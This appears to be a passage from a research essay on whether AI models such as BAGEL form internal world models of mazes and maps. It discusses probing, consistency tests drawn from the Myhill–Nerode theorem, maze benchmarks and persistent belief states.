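Without a clear linear code for the walls, Hallway often produced routes that crossed them. On 6×6 mazes with forks, which it had never trained on, it reached the goal 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its routes were valid, meaning they crossed no walls. Jirpy reached the goal in 99.2% of these mazes, and 84.0% of its routes were valid. A model can evidently represent where the goal is, and which cells lie on the way, without taking much of the maze into account.

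Jirpy's wall code improved most during the same parts of training as its maze-solving. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the code. Some of their other models solved mazes fairly well without any layout that a linear probe could read. Spies and colleagues did show, by intervening on other models, that switching a connection on can change the route.

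One could train the same probes on BAGEL. A 5×5 maze has 40 inner borders, 24 of them open, so a probe that always answered "open" would score 60%. The probes should use text tokens, because image tokens might preserve the walls simply as part of the picture. One should also score borders far from the route separately, since BAGEL needs information about the nearby ones to follow the text.

A low score on the distant walls would be hard to interpret because BAGEL may not need to store them. The picture stays in its context, so it can attend to the picture at any point instead of copying the layout into its text tokens. To test whether it copies the layout anyway, one could block attention to the image tokens once the question ends and check whether BAGEL still solves the maze.

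### Two routes to the same place

Even if the probes could decode every wall, BAGEL might not combine the walls and its position into a consistent representation of where it can go. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) introduces a test of this consistency that uses only a model's outputs.

A model can pass the usual test, which checks whether its next move is legal, without keeping any record of the board. In a game where players drop discs into any column that isn't full, on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before the difference between them affects which moves are legal.

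Their alternative comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata, which are systems with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. For any two different states of a minimal automaton, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same sequences are legal after both.

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two histories that lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let *B* be the set of shortest sequences that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and let *B*ₘ be the shortest sequences that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. Then

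recall = share of *B* that the model accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂

precision = share of *B*ₘ that is really legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂

When *q*₁ and *q*₂ are different states, these measure how well the model tells the two apart, which they call *distinction*. When the two histories lead to the same state, *B* is empty and any sequence in *B*ₘ is a mistake. Precision in this case, which they call *compression*, is 1 if the model treats the histories alike and 0 if it doesn't.

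"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride is an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the current intersection, much as the BAGEL probe predicts the current cell.

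| Training data | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model gives reason for caution in interpreting the BAGEL probe. A probe identified the model's position among thousands of intersections 91% of the time, yet the model usually accepted different onward routes depending on how it had reached a place. Even the random-walk model, whose probe score was almost perfect, passed the compression test only half the time.

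Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using real streets wherever they could. They had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The incoherence made the shortest-route model less reliable when it had to take detours. It produced valid routes 99% of the time with no detours, 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. BAGEL's maze solutions head for the goal, so its fine-tuning resembles the shortest-route condition more than the random walks.

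Vafa and colleagues also tested two models from the original Othello study. The one trained on random legal games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly, though the two had scored about the same on earlier tests. Training on varied histories may force a model to treat histories that lead to the same state as equivalent.

A version for BAGEL would compare the probabilities it gives to the same continuation after two histories that end at the same cell. If a maze has only one route between any two cells, at least one of those histories must double back. In the example maze, one text could go right from (2, 1) and then down to (3, 3). Another could first go down from (2, 1) into the dead end, return, and then follow the same path. From (3, 3), both should continue left, down, left and down. The comparison should cover only moves towards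 the goal. BAGEL's training solutions don't include every legal walk, so a low probability for going back up the corridor would not be an error.

The pairs of mazes with identical text would work well for the distinction test, because only the walls in the pictures determine which continuations are right.

### Learning something new about the same state

A year later, Vafa and some of the same co-authors used a different method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025). They fine-tune a model on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, and look at how it generalises. For example, they give every board position a random label of 0 or 1, show the model some labelled games, and ask it to label others. A model that organises games by board position should give two games with the same board the same label.

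They repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores:

R-IB = probability of equal predictions for two inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of equal predictions for two inputs in different states

The reported scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are needed because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB.

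One of the test worlds is close to a maze. An agent in a corridor of five cells moves left, moves right or stays put. After the models were trained on sequences of these moves, their top predictions were always legal. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running state at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping states by which moves are legal next. In the five-cell corridor, the three middle cells allow the same moves, so a model can make only legal moves without telling those cells apart. Their results fit this explanation. In both the corridor and Othello, predictions for two different states were more alike when the states had the same legal moves. When they trained models to output the whole Othello board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the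 same legal moves as the true board.

Cells in a straight stretch of a maze are interchangeable in the same way, so a model could merge them. A probe distinguishes columns and rows almost perfectly from BAGEL's hidden states at the placeholders, which is evidence that those states don't merge the cells. BAGEL's later computation might still not use the difference. One could test this by giving each of the 25 cells a random label, fine-tuning BAGEL to output the label at some placeholders, and checking whether the labels carry over to the same cells in new mazes.

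I would treat a poor result on this test as weaker evidence than a failure on compression, because fine-tuning may rely on some easier feature of the data even if the model also represents the state. In Othello, for example, the transformer in the 2025 study scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better overall than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet editing the board inside Othello-GPT reliably changes its moves. A model can therefore use its representation of the board for the task it was trained on, but rely first on something else when it learns a new task.

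### Testing the rule

A model may also encode its present state accurately but predict the next one badly. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* gives a clear example from outside mazes.

This 2026 study examines 90 trained versions of models that predict how a vehicle will move. A decoder applied to the hidden state of the true future recovered the vehicle's measurements with a median R² of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It reached only 0.87 when applied to the hidden state the model predicted for half a second ahead. Assuming that nothing would change gave 0.96, which none of the 90 versions beat. A network trained directly on the measurements reached 0.99, so the information needed for a good forecast was available.

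*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports a similar gap for learned models of a nerve cell. Given the hidden state and the applied voltage, a decoder recovered one of the cell's internal variables with an R² above 0.99, but on the same points, the score for agreement between the learned and true rules of change was between 0.11 and 0.30. Making a state readable and learning how it changes may conflict in training, since *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that putting more weight on predictable hidden states made them retain less of the picture.

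These models deal with continuous quantities, whereas a maze has only 25 cells and four moves, so its rule should be much easier to learn. But the BAGEL probe doesn't test whether BAGEL has learned that rule, since BAGEL might read the route off the picture without applying the rule to each move.

*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026) offers a more direct test. A model receives a small maze drawn in keyboard characters and a list of one, two, four or eight actions, and must name the final cell without seeing any position in between. The actions are random, so some run into walls. Each combination of maze type and number of actions has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples from different mazes.

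An ordinary transformer trained from scratch learned simple moves but became less accurate as the mazes and action lists grew. A transformer with a two-dimensional memory that starts from the map and changes with each action reached 100% accuracy on some of the tasks where the ordinary one did not. Potapov takes anything below 100% as a sign that a model hasn't fully learned the rules. That standard is strict, since a model that has learned the rules could still make mistakes by misreading the map.

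In the example maze, suppose BAGEL is given the starting cell (2, 1) and the actions right, right, down. The second move runs into the wall beside (3, 1), so the correct final cell is (3, 2). A model that adds up moves and ignores walls would end at (4, 2), and one that stops at the first failed move would end at (3, 1). A probe on the token for each action could show which of these BAGEL represents, without asking it to write any position.

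### Larger mazes and other formats

Results from behavioural tests on other mazes are mixed and often poor. The tests cover models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't show the limits of current models.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four language models the same mazes in two text formats, with 50 mazes of each size. One format lists the connected cells. The other, which they call visual, is a grid of characters with "#" for walls. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes, 78% of 6×6 and 80% of 7×7 from the lists, but only 34%, 28% and 16% from the grids. On 5×5 mazes, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78% from the lists and 26% from the grids, and DeepSeek-Chat solved 74% and 30%. GPT-5 mini did about the same with both, at 30% and 32%.

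The researchers also asked the same distance question twice in one prompt. Gemini usually repeated its whole search, while Claude often referred back to its earlier answer. The researchers conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models and rely on methods tied to a particular format. They did not examine internal representations, and they note that a model may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

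A model can give a wrong route because it misreads the input, misrepresents the position or walls, chooses the wrong moves, or writes the answer incorrectly. If Gemini misreads a grid of characters, that is not evidence about what it represents after reading a list. The results count against the claim that a single model of the maze works equally well from any description, which is stronger than what Wu and colleagues claim. Training a wall probe on one format and applying it to the other would test the stronger claim directly.

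The August 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues show how much a model's score can depend on reading the input. They used pictures of 10×10 mazes with black cells as walls, grouped by route length: up to 6 moves for easy, 7 to 17 for medium and 18 to 30 for hard. With reasoning in text, BAGEL solved 5% of the easy mazes and none of the medium or hard ones. GPT-5.4 solved 100% of the easy mazes, 83% of the medium and 74% of the hard.

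Drawing grid lines and coordinates on the pictures doesn't change the maze, but it raised the success rate on easy mazes from 25% to 90% for the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B and from 35% to 85% for the unified model Nano Banana 2. Much of these two models' difficulty must therefore have been in locating cells in the picture. BAGEL rose only to 15% (three of 20 mazes), so it has other problems as well.

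This was BAGEL without maze training, which solved none of the 5×5 mazes even though the position probe beat chance on it. Nobody has reported how the fine-tuned version does on 10×10 mazes. Its performance wouldn't necessarily decline gradually. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested language agents on tasks with a known state and found that, near a critical point, a single additional step can make their tracking of that state collapse.

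Mazes that the solver cannot see are harder still. In Potapov (2026), *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, an agent must find a key, a treasure and the exit, and it learns about the maze only from messages, such as a report that a wall blocks the way. On the simplest 3×3 mazes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 79% of attempts and GPT-5 mini in 65%, compared with 24% for random moves. On 5×4 mazes with rivers and pits that move the agent unexpectedly, neither model did better than random moves.

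In a few runs on those 5×4 mazes, two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored about 30% and 40%. When they could write notes to themselves before each move, they scored 60% and 70%. Potapov infers that the models had not built the information in these notes internally, even though it follows from the messages they had already received.

The evidence does not fully support this inference, because writing notes also gives a model more computation and a chance to plan, and may make an existing internal state easier to use. The contrast with BAGEL is still informative. Written positions brought no visible benefit in 5×5 mazes that the model could see in full, but notes roughly doubled success where it had to piece the maze together. Internal tracking may be reliable enough for the first task but not the second.

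### A world model without a lasting belief state

Wu and colleagues read their probe result as evidence that BAGEL "already possesses the capability for implicit world modeling". *Beyond Structural Unification*, a position paper by Luo, Bai and colleagues (October 2026), describes unified models as "lacking a persistent internal belief state across tasks". These statements are mostly about different things, although they sound contradictory.

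By a belief state, Luo and colleagues mean a record that a model keeps, revises and reuses as it answers questions about a scene, edits it and discusses it again. They propose to build one with an update of this form:

*b̃*ₜ = *U*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

*b*ₜ = *c*ₜ *b̃*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ) *b*ₜ₋₁

Here *b* is the belief state, *e* the new evidence and *a* the last action. *U* computes a candidate state, and *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it replaces the old one. In a maze, *b* would have to contain the current cell and the walls, and *U* would have to include the rule for moves. The gate *c* would let the model keep its old belief state when new evidence is unreliable.

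There is little real conflict over the current cell. Luo and colleagues did no probing, and they accept that models have internal states, which they call implicit and transient. But they also write that models encode intermediate inferences only in the tokens they generate. The BAGEL result is evidence against that claim, since every placeholder is the same word.

Neither paper has evidence on whether BAGEL represents the walls or the rule for moving. This is a bigger problem for Wu and colleagues, because their definition of world modelling includes predicting the next state, which the position probe doesn't test.

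The remaining difference is how long a state lasts. BAGEL's earlier hidden states remain available while it solves a maze, but a new request that omits the earlier text starts without them. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the states last longer, and their experiment doesn't go beyond the end of each maze.

Luo and colleagues propose to test this by having a model interpret, explain, edit and reinterpret the same material, and comparing it with a similar model that has no lasting state. A maze version could stop BAGEL at (3, 3), ask about a wall in a distant corner, have it redraw the maze with one wall removed to open a shortcut, and then tell it to continue. A model with a lasting and complete belief state would continue from (3, 3), take the shortcut, and give the same answer about the distant wall when asked again. Wall probes before and after the edit should differ only where the wall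 was removed. If BAGEL continued from (3, 3) but didn't take the shortcut, it would have a readable position but would not have updated its model of the maze.
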